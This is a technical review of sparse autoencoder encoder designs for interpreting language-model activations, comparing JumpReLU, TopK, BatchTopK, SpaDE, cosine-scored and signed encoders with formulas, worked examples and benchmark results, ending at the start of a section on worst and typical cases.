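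They estimate this from a batch of data using straight-through gradients, which replace the true slope of zero with an invented one in the backward pass. For the penalty's step function, the invented slope is −1/ε when u_i lies within a window of width ε around θ_i, and zero elsewhere. The size of its average over a batch depends on how many pre-activations lie near the threshold, so it gives an estimate of p_i(θ_i). A narrow window makes the estimate noisy and a wide one makes it biased. They used ε = 0.001 on normalized activations. Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty, so W and D learn from the reconstruction error alone.

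"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three sites, after 8 billion training tokens. The main measure was the increase in the model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaced the activation. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently caused a smaller increase than Gated, and an equal or slightly smaller one than TopK. It also took less compute to train than either, because it needs neither Gated's second decoder pass nor TopK's sorting. Its main drawback was that more of its latents fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated's did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

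L0 can depend steeply on the penalty's weight λ. In ReLU SAEs that *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the number of active latents from about 7 to 151. *Jumping Ahead* includes a version of the penalty that lets the researcher set L0 directly:

λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

This pushes L0 toward a chosen target, whether it is above or below. Ghosh and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs this way in 2026, with λ fixed at 1 and L0 targets of 80 and 160.

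### TopK

OpenAI researchers solved the same problems more simply a month before JumpReLU appeared. Gao and colleagues adopted the k-sparse autoencoder, which Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

The loss is just the squared error, so there is no penalty to cause shrinkage. L0 is always k. Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU, but this made no visible difference because the k largest values are almost always positive.

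TopK can produce dead latents, which never activate. A latent outside the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient. If it falls too far below the cutoff, it may never activate again. Dead latents also occur with other encoders. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, which made the reconstruction substantially worse and wasted compute.

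Two remedies reduce the number of dead latents. The first is to initialize the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it writes. The second is to add an auxiliary loss, a small multiple of ‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂ is the error left by the active latents and ê is a reconstruction of that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. This gives dead latents a gradient toward reconstructing what the active latents miss. Common choices are 512 dead latents and a multiplier of 1/32. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

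On GPT-2 small, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size. In substitution tests with 131,072 latents, TopK gave the lowest cross-entropy at a given L0 of the designs Gao and colleagues tried, and its advantage in cross-entropy was larger than its advantage in squared error. TopK reconstructions also did less damage to the model's predictions than others with the same squared error.

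Even so, when the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although loss recovered was 98.2%. That percentage is high because the baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's output, so even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss.

TopK also ties the SAE to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Replacing the TopK function with a fixed threshold after training worked as well as TopK if it left fewer than k latents active on average, but worse if it left more. Adding a second loss term at 4k largely solved both problems, but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

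A more basic limitation is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complex it is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and that constraining only the average number of latents per token would be better.

### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) constrains the average number of active latents per input. The encoder pools the pre-activations of all n inputs in a training batch and keeps the n × k largest. If the two inputs in the table form a batch and k = 2, it keeps the four largest of their eight pre-activations, which are 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The strong input therefore gets three active latents and the weak one gets one, whereas TopK would give two to each. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term for dead latents.

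Pooling makes the code for one input depend on which other inputs happen to be in the batch. This is acceptable in training but not when a researcher wants to know which features a particular text activates. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived:

θ = E[min of the positive latents in a batch]

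In use, a BatchTopK encoder is therefore a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for the whole dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes the same conversion and treats both designs as the state of the art.

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a billion tokens, with L0 at or near 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK and raised the model's cross-entropy less, on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every L0, but a lower cross-entropy only at L0 = 16. The number of latents BatchTopK activated varied widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the beginning of each text, which carries little information.

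*Jumping Ahead* can't show whether JumpReLU or BatchTopK is better, because it tested TopK but not BatchTopK and reported results only for Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues could match JumpReLU's L0 only approximately, by choosing three values of λ for each model.

### One step of sparse coding

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK may look like unrelated engineering choices, but Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three from the sparse coding problem, with a general penalty R in place of the sum of absolute values:

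minimize over z: ½‖x − b − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The proximal gradient method solves this by repeating two operations. The first moves the code a short way down the gradient of the reconstruction error. With a step size of 1, this gives

u = z + Dᵀ(x − b − Dz)

where Dᵀ is the transpose of D. The second operation replaces u with a nearby vector that has a smaller penalty:

prox(u) = the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

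Start from a code of zeros. The first operation then reduces to u = Dᵀ(x − b), which multiplies the activation by every atom. This is already the linear part of an SAE encoder, with the transposed dictionary as its weights. The second operation depends on the penalty:

- If R is the sum of the latents and negative values are forbidden, each entry becomes max(u_i − λ, 0). This is soft thresholding, and it approaches the plain ReLU as λ approaches zero.
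- If R is the number of active latents, keeping an entry adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds ½u_i². It is worth keeping only if u_i is greater than √(2λ), which gives JumpReLU with that threshold.
- If R allows at most k active latents and imposes no other cost, the nearest allowed vector keeps the k largest entries. This is TopK.

The numbers in the table follow from these rules. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.125. Dropping the pre-activation of 0.3 adds only 0.045 to the objective, which is less than λ, so it should be dropped. Dropping 0.9 would add 0.405, which is more than λ, so it should be kept.

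An SAE replaces Dᵀ with a trainable matrix W and −Dᵀb with a trainable offset, so that this one step can come closer to the full solution. The ordinary SAE encoder is therefore an unrolled sparse coder with a single step. Repeating the step under an L1 penalty gives ISTA, a standard iterative algorithm for sparse coding. Under all three penalties, latents cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues drop this restriction in their encoder, AbsTopK.

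If the atoms are at right angles and have unit length, the single step with Dᵀ is exact. The reconstruction error then equals ‖z − Dᵀ(x − b)‖² plus a constant, so the second operation solves the whole problem. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't meet this condition. With the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, one step gives the pre-activations (0.6, 0.8, 1). TopK with k = 1 finds the right code, (0, 0, 1), but with k = 2 it returns (0, 0.8, 1), although the third atom alone reconstructs the activation perfectly. Only a second step would subtract the third atom's contribution, because the term Dz is zero in the first.

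Zhu and colleagues argue that the derivation also explains why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU, because a plain ReLU corresponds to a penalty with λ close to zero and so does little to enforce sparsity. This argument is only partly convincing, since a ReLU encoder with learned offsets can create the missing threshold by lowering them, though this causes shrinkage. The derivation also assumes a fixed dictionary, while the Gated experiments suggest that most of the improvement comes from better directions.

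### Fidelity at equal L0

Independent comparisons rank ReLU last but differ on the gaps between the other designs. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that at L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and finally ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally, but ReLU was still behind. On the synthetic data of SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK were roughly equal in both reconstruction and latent quality.

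The encoders differ more on substitution KL. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, trained ReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. As L0 increased, the KL divergence for ReLU and Gated fell from about 400 to 350, while for TopK it stayed below 150. The paper gives no unit. The values are too large to be plausible per-token averages, so they may be sums over each 512-token text, in nats (natural-log units). That would be about 0.8 to 0.7 nats per token for ReLU and Gated, and less than 0.3 for TopK.

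The ratio between the designs doesn't depend on the unit, but it may not hold in other experiments. Shi and colleagues found Gated almost identical to ReLU, which conflicts with both SAEBench and the original Gated experiments. They trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in *Jumping Ahead*, and Gated may need more data or more careful tuning than TopK.

In SAEBench, fidelity and feature quality diverged most clearly for Matryoshka SAEs, which had worse fidelity than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but the best scores for absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. They also matched the known features best in SynthSAEBench, despite poor reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs use the same encoder function as BatchTopK and change only the training objective, which makes smaller, nested parts of the dictionary each reconstruct the input on their own. ReLU SAEs had the worst fidelity and also the worst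 scores for absorption and RAVEL, so replacing ReLU did improve features by those two measures.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a large set of SAEs on the Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it a "slight Pareto improvement" over Gated and TopK. The paper does not repeat the comparison.

### Interpretability ratings

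Human raters have not found a clear difference in interpretability between these designs. In the Gated study, 12 raters judged 342 latents from Gated and ReLU SAEs without knowing which type each came from, except for one group of latents that they rated separately. They rated whether each latent was interpretable as "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2). The average was 0.13 higher for Gated, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a significance test did not rule out chance (p = 0.06). The raters were the paper's authors and their colleagues. A study of this size could easily miss a small real difference.

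In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and rated those from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs similarly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues also had the language model Gemini Flash describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations from the descriptions. The correlation between predicted and actual activations differed slightly on average between the designs, but varied far more among latents of the same design. An SAE with random weights scored markedly lower than the trained ones. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test does not show how well the descriptions apply to new text.

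Gao and colleagues used an automated method to compare ReLU and TopK. They described latents by short patterns of tokens, some with wildcards, and checked how well the patterns predicted activations. At similar L0, recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU, while precision was only slightly lower. They attribute this to TopK's removal of weak, spurious activations. But simple token patterns can't capture abstract features, so the result may not apply to the whole dictionary.

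Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 latents per SAE from 1 to 5. TopK's rating fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as L0 rose from 48 to 72, and ReLU and Gated scored lower throughout that range. They also counted more than 3,000 interpretable latents for TopK, against just over 1,000 for each of the other two. Both results cover only contexts in which a latent's value exceeded 15, which puts ReLU at a disadvantage because shrinkage lowers its values even where it detects the right feature. Shi and colleagues call the ratings indicative.

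### Encoders that save compute

All of these encoders multiply every activation by the whole matrix W, although only a few dozen latents end up active. Mudide found that wider TopK SAEs took substantially longer to train, and suspected that this multiplication was a major bottleneck. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the SAE into smaller expert SAEs and adds a router, a small network that sends each activation to one expert, so that only that expert's encoder has to run. Shi and colleagues credit the design with better reconstruction for a fixed amount of compute. This does not imply better reconstruction for a fixed number of latents, because a feature that occurs in inputs sent to different experts needs a separate latent in each. Mudide agrees that routing to a single expert forces such duplicates. Factorized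 encoders such as KronSAE reduce the multiplication in another way. They compute two short vectors and form a latent from each pair of entries, one from each vector, so two vectors of 64 entries yield 4,096 latents from only 128 learned directions. However, latents that share an entry cannot learn their input directions independently, even if the features they should detect are unrelated.

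## Does the way an encoder scores a match change which features are found?

The encoders described so far score each latent by the dot product of the activation with a row of W, and nearly all of them allow only non-negative values. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that these choices amount to assumptions about the shape of features. An SAE can therefore miss a concept the model uses if the concept's shape doesn't fit those assumptions.

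### What a dot product assumes

Hindupur and colleagues treat the sparsifying function as a projection. It takes the vector of pre-activations u and returns the nearest code in a set S of allowed codes:

Π(u) = the v in S that minimizes ‖v − u‖²

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, vectors in S must also have at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which determines which latents are on. This is close to the sparse coding derivation in the previous section, but uses a constraint instead of a penalty.

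The set S and the linear map together determine a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. For ReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU's threshold shifts the boundary but can't bend it. A TopK encoder keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so each latent's region is made of wedges that spread out from the origin. This lets TopK separate concepts by angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which suits the data only if all concepts need the same number.

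Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. No single flat boundary separates the middle one from both others, and the angle is the same for all three, so it can't separate them either. Hindupur and colleagues cite features of this kind in recurrent networks, where magnitude carries part of the meaning. They also cite features that need different numbers of dimensions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while a single direction can represent truth.

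### Distances to prototypes

SpaDE, the encoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed to handle both cases, replaces each row of W with a prototype w_i, a point in activation space. It scores latents by their squared distance from the activation:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_1‖², …, −λ‖x − w_m‖²)

Sparsemax projects the scores onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. It subtracts one threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the rest add up to 1. In the example, with a prototype at each of the three distances and λ = 1, an activation at 2 has scores of −1, 0 and −1. The threshold is −1 and the code is (0, 1, 0), so the middle concept has its own latent. An activation at 1.75 gets the code (0.25, 0.75, 0). A larger λ makes the code sparser, and doubling it changes this code to (0, 1, 0).

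SpaDE is closer to an ordinary encoder than it looks. Expanding the square gives

−λ‖x − w_i‖² = 2λ w_i·x − λ‖w_i‖² − λ‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every latent, so sparsemax cancels it, leaving a dot product plus an offset. The important difference is that the threshold depends on how well all the other prototypes match. A latent switches off when other prototypes are much closer, so the region where it is active can have a boundary on every side. Hindupur and colleagues prove that SpaDE equals a ReLU encoder whose weights and offsets change from one region of activation space to another.

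Four experiments compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. The simplest used clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but stayed below about 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, while the best SpaDE latent for each scored 1. SpaDE also split one cluster in two, a sign that its latents can become too specialized.

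The next experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of directions. The other three encoders adjusted how many latents they used and stayed below 20% on nearly all clusters. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, which also varies how many latents it uses.

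The other two experiments used trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, some SpaDE latents identified parts of speech with a perfect F1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On DINOv2 vision network activations for photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's latents were the best at picking out single classes, with a perfect F1 for a few, including gas pumps and French horns.

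These results support the claim that encoders differ in which concepts they can isolate, but the test conditions favored SpaDE. The concepts were mutually exclusive, so each activation belonged to one cluster and a prototype could lie at its center. An activation that sums many features in superposition may be far from the prototype of any one of them. The vision SAEs also had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activations, so the experiment did not test a large dictionary with overlapping atoms.

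The encoders in this comparison share another assumption, that each activation can be coded without using its neighbors. For images, this can leave holes in a latent's map of an object. Mencattini and colleagues built an encoder that first estimates a patch's code from the surrounding patches and then codes the remainder. A loss term encourages the estimates for neighboring patches to be similar. With TopK on DINOv2, the best latent's F1 for an object class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail.

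### Cosine scoring

A dot product grows with the length of the activation as well as with the match in direction:

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

This length has little effect on the output of most recent language models, because a step called RMSNorm rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer reads it. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the activation before this step. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of the activations of random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as swapping lengths.

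Their encoder scores a latent by

s_i = e^b ‖x_c‖^a cos(x_c, w_i) + c_i

where x_c is the activation minus the decoder's offset, and a and b are learned numbers. With a = 0 the length has no effect, and with a = 1 the score is a dot product again, up to a constant factor. Suppose one activation has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 with the latent's direction, and another has length 10 and a cosine of only 0.3. Their dot products are 1.8 and 3, so the poorer match scores higher. With a = 0.26, and leaving out the constants, the scores are 1.08 and 0.55.

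When all latents shared one exponent, training produced a value of roughly 0.26. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. However, training started from a = 0, so these low values are weaker evidence against the dot product than they would be if training had started from a = 1.

In their main comparison, Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 80 on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They changed only the score and trained each version three times.

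| Measure | Dot product | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

Variance explained differed by at most 0.4%, and the KL scores ranged from 0.984 to 0.985. The gain in probing accuracy is about four times the smallest reliable gap that Chanin calculated for one-latent probing, and it is much larger than the spread between training runs.

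These results are compatible because the measures test different things. Variance explained and the KL score depend only on the sum of the active atoms, and different sets of latents can produce nearly the same sum. Automated interpretation scored a sample of 1,000 latents from each SAE one at a time, so it can't show which concepts the dictionary covers. One-latent probing depends only on the best latent for each labelled concept, so gaining a few good latents can greatly improve a dictionary's score.

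Naihin and Stambler looked for those latents by matching the two dictionaries. They counted two latents as a match if their firing across tokens had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their atoms had a cosine above 0.7, which gave 8,661 matches. The 55,789 unmatched latents of the standard SAE had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, which suggests that many of them respond to the vector's length. When the probes could use only matched latents, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. Naihin and Stambler conclude that most of the gain comes from features that the standard SAE never learned.

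Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They computed a trained SAE's latents with the other score, without changing its weights. Probing accuracy depended on the score used to compute the latents, while reconstruction still depended on the score used in training. If changing the score is enough to make a standard SAE probe well, its encoder's directions already contained at least some of the missing concepts, and the effect of length obscured them.

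The figures for the quarter of tokens with the longest activations are also hard to reconcile with the averages. In one training run, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, and variance explained was −184. Naihin and Stambler point out that this score divides the error by the variance within the quarter, which is small. But a reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the activation has a squared error of at least 72 times the activation's squared length. If errors that large were typical of the quarter, variance explained over all tokens could not be 0.77. A few extreme tokens may account for the ratio of 9.5.

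Cosine scoring helps with TopK and AbsTopK as well as BatchTopK. It raised one-latent accuracy by 5 to 7 points with TopK and by 12 to 14 with AbsTopK. Both select latents separately for each token, so long activations can't take latents away from other tokens, as they can with BatchTopK. Naihin and Stambler did not test cosine scoring with JumpReLU or Gated encoders.

The advantage of cosine scoring depends on the task and the model. On Qwen3-8B, the gains were largest for language and code detection, but a gain of 9.1 points remained without those tasks. On sentiment, the dot product was better by 3.5 points, perhaps because vector length carries useful information there. The gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. Cosine scoring lost its advantage in the deeper layers of three models that use LayerNorm, a different normalization step. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm lets some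 information about length through, but they have not tested this.

### Signed codes

If a model represents "man" and "woman" as opposite directions along one axis, an SAE with only non-negative latents needs two latents with opposite atoms to represent both. Zhu and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity and splits a single concept in two. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. For the pre-activations (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −1.5) and k = 2, TopK returns (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (2.0, 0, 0, −1.5). In one of their SAEs, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

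Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models of up to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error at most levels of L0, preserved the models' predictions better, and scored higher on probing and steering tasks. Its advantage was especially clear on spurious correlation removal (SCR), one of the measures that Chanin's audit found unreliable. The comparison with JumpReLU is weak because Zhu and colleagues varied its L0 by adjusting the threshold by hand.

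They also used the latents to steer models away from harmful answers. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9. The HarmBench and MMLU scores were 79.1 and 75.0 with JumpReLU, and 78.2 and 75.2 with TopK. They were 80.6 and 75.8 with a simple method that uses labelled examples to find the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

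Other comparisons have not reproduced AbsTopK's reconstruction gain. Nelson and colleagues, who use AbsTopK as a component of their own SAE, found that it reconstructed worse than TopK on both Pythia-160M and DINOv2. They suspect that a difference in training procedure explains this. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, AbsTopK had an R² of 0.666 on MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, against 0.711 for an ordinary Gated SAE at the same L0. In that comparison, AbsTopK had a separate encoder matrix while the Gated SAE reused its decoder's directions, so the two differed in more than how they handle sign.

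The sign-aware gated SAE combines signed latents with the Gated design. Its activation function, Bi-Jump-ReLU, sets a latent to zero when the gate's pre-activation is between two learned thresholds, −δ⁻ and δ⁺. The latent is positive above the upper threshold and negative below the lower one. A separate path computes the magnitude, as in the Gated SAE. If a fraction p of features come in opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents as an unsigned one.

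To test this saving, the study compared sign-aware SAEs of 16,384 latents with Gated SAEs of 32,768 at three sites in each of two language models. With 64 active latents, R² differed by −0.008 to +0.022. The share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware SAEs, which also weakens the comparison, since a Gated SAE with most of its latents dead doesn't really have twice the capacity. Compared with Gated SAEs of the same width, the sign-aware SAEs still had R² values 0.017 and 0.013 higher on MLP outputs, but were slightly worse on attention outputs.

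In a blinded audit, signed latents seldom represented opposites. Two language models examined the contexts on each side of 150 sign-aware latents, without knowing which type of SAE each latent came from. They agreed on a verdict for 135 latents and found a coherent opposition in only two. They judged the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings of latents (65%) and AbsTopK latents (59%). A signed dictionary may therefore use fewer latents without needing fewer descriptions, because a researcher usually has to interpret each side separately.

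The two sides have opposite effects on the model's output. Pushing an activation up and down along a sign-aware latent's atom produced changes in next-token log-probabilities with an average correlation of −0.83. Pushes of the same size in random directions gave positive correlations of 0.35 to 0.49, so the effect is not automatic, although some of it is expected because a small push and its reverse cancel in any smooth system. Replacing the single signed latent with two nearly opposite latents from a Gated SAE also gave positive correlations.

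### Coupling the encoder to the decoder

The remaining choice is how closely a latent's encoder row should match its atom. Cunningham and colleagues made the two identical. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls such an SAE tied, although its encoder and decoder still have separate offsets. In an untied SAE, the two directions can differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between them in published SAEs. The average was about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, though it fell to about 0.55 in early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout the model.

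It can be useful for a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, because an untied encoder can then cancel some interference between overlapping atoms. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation consists only of the second. A tied encoder gives the first latent a false reading of 0.6, which it must leave to the threshold to remove. An untied encoder can use the row (1, −0.75) instead, whose dot product is 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second, although its cosine with the first atom is only 0.8.

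Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the opposite intuition, that the two directions should agree. Their alignment score is the dot product of a latent's encoder row and its atom. Multiplying the row and dividing the atom by the same number changes neither the score nor the reconstruction. Changing the length of only one of them affects the reconstruction, and the score reflects this while the cosine does not. A score of 1 means the latent responds to its own atom at the right strength. In published SAEs on three language models, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier to describe automatically (correlation 0.32).

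Their method forces every score to be 1. It trains a free vector a_i for each latent and computes the encoder row from it:

w_i = a_i + ((1 − a_i·d_i) / ‖d_i‖²) d_i

This adds just enough of the atom d_i to bring the dot product to 1. With d_i = (1, 0) and a_i = (0.4, −0.75), it adds 0.6 times the atom and gives (1, −0.75), the row that removed the interference above. Under this constraint the row can still vary in any direction perpendicular to the atom, whereas tying fixes it completely.

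Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Aligned SAEs reconstructed better than standard ReLU SAEs at matched L0 and had almost no dead latents, while about 20% of latents were dead in the smallest standard dictionaries. With TopK and BatchTopK, alignment also reduced dead latents and improved reconstruction when many latents were active. Two aligned SAEs trained from different random starts had more similar dictionaries than two standard ones. Weight tying also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

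The evidence for better individual features is weaker. The correlations come from SAEs trained without the constraint, and they don't show that forcing a poor latent's score to 1 makes it meaningful. On SCR, the test that used labelled concepts, alignment consistently improved results on Pythia. On Gemma, it made them slightly worse at L0 up to about 110 and better above that. Since SCR is unreliable, better reconstruction, fewer dead latents and greater stability are stronger reasons to use the method.

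Other methods couple the two matrices more loosely. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder but let the two diverge during training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the size of both matrices' weights. If the atoms have unit length, a squared penalty affects only the encoder. The shortest encoder row whose dot product with a unit atom is 1 is the atom itself, so this penalty favors a tied encoder but lets a row differ from its atom where that reduces the reconstruction error enough.

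## Why can a one-pass encoder miss the right code, and does a deeper one do better?

Suppose a dictionary has two atoms, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation consists of a alone at strength 1. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each atom gives latent a the correct score of 1, but it also gives latent b a score of 0.6, although b is absent. A threshold of 0.6 would set that score to zero. But if the activation is b alone at strength 0.6, latent b also scores 0.6, and the same threshold would remove a real feature. Latent b should be 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, and no function of its score alone can return both. The problem gets worse when a is stronger, since a at strength 2 gives latent b a false score of 1.2.

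Comparing the two latents removes the conflict. When the activation is a, latent a has the higher score, and subtracting a leaves nothing for latent b to represent. When the activation is 0.6b, latent a scores only 0.36, so latent b has the higher score, and subtracting 0.6b leaves nothing for latent a. One latent goes down because another already accounts for the same evidence, which researchers call explaining away.

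Real activations contain many features at once. Vafaii and colleagues write the score of a latent, for a perfectly learned dictionary with atoms of unit length, as

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from every other active feature. Small overlaps can add up. If three features are active at strength 1 and their atoms each have a dot product of 0.2 with dᵢ, together they produce the same false score of 0.6 as the single close neighbor in the example. Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel.

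An untied encoder can cancel the interference between a and b by using the row (0, 1.25) for latent b, but only because there are as many dimensions as atoms. If the dictionary also contains c = (0, 1), that row gives latent b a false score of 1.25 on c. Only the row (0, 0) scores zero on both a and c, and it never detects b. SAE dictionaries usually have many more atoms than dimensions, so their encoders have to compromise. The same compromise also has to serve every input, and *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) describes this as an inherent conflict with finding the best code for each one.

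### The amortization gap theorem

For a fixed dictionary, the amortization gap on one activation is the loss of the encoder's code minus the lowest loss that any code achieves:

gap(x) = L(x, f(x)) − min over z of L(x, z)

Here L is the sparse coding loss, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Take the two-atom dictionary, the activation a and λ = 0.1. An encoder that uses the atoms as rows and applies a ReLU returns (1, 0.6). Its loss is 0.52, of which 0.36 is squared error and 0.16 is the penalty. The best code is (0.95, 0), with a loss of 0.0975, so the gap between the two losses is 0.4225. If the row for latent b is (0, 1.25) instead, the encoder returns (1, 0) and the gap shrinks to 0.0025.

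O'Neill and colleagues prove that in a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, no choice of rows removes the gap on every input. They consider N features, of which at most K are active at a time, where K is at least 2 and any such combination can occur. A linear map adds up the active features' directions in an activation with M dimensions, where

K log(N/K) ≤ M < N

leaving out a constant factor. The map must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the length of any sufficiently sparse vector. Under these conditions, different sparse codes produce different activations, and sparse coding can recover the right one. The three-atom example doesn't meet them, because b at strength 1 gives the same activation as a at 0.6 together with c at 0.8. No method could be right about both. The theorem matters because it covers cases in which a correct answer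 exists and an SAE encoder still can't always return it.

The proof uses the matrix R = WD, where entry Rᵢⱼ is the score of latent i when feature j is active at strength 1. R has N rows and N columns, but every score comes from an activation with only M dimensions, so the rank of R, the number of independent rows, is at most M. When feature j is active alone, latent j must score 1, and every other latent must score zero or less, since the ReLU turns negative scores into zero. When features i and j are both active at strength 1, latent i scores 1 + Rᵢⱼ, which must still equal 1, so Rᵢⱼ must be zero. This holds for every pair, so R must have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank N, which is more than M, so no suitable W exists.

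The argument depends on the pairs because a ReLU can hide negative interference only on a latent that should be off. Suppose feature j lowers latent i's score by 0.2. When only j is active, latent i scores −0.2 and the ReLU correctly returns zero. When features i and j are both active, latent i has a value of 0.8 instead of 1.

O'Neill and colleagues write the proof for a ReLU encoder without offsets. They state that it extends to encoders with offsets, and offsets made no significant difference to the SAE in their synthetic experiments. The proof's step with two active features also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, because both leave the values of active latents unchanged. It doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or iterations, because these apply a nonlinearity before the last matrix multiplication.

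### Worst cases and typical cases

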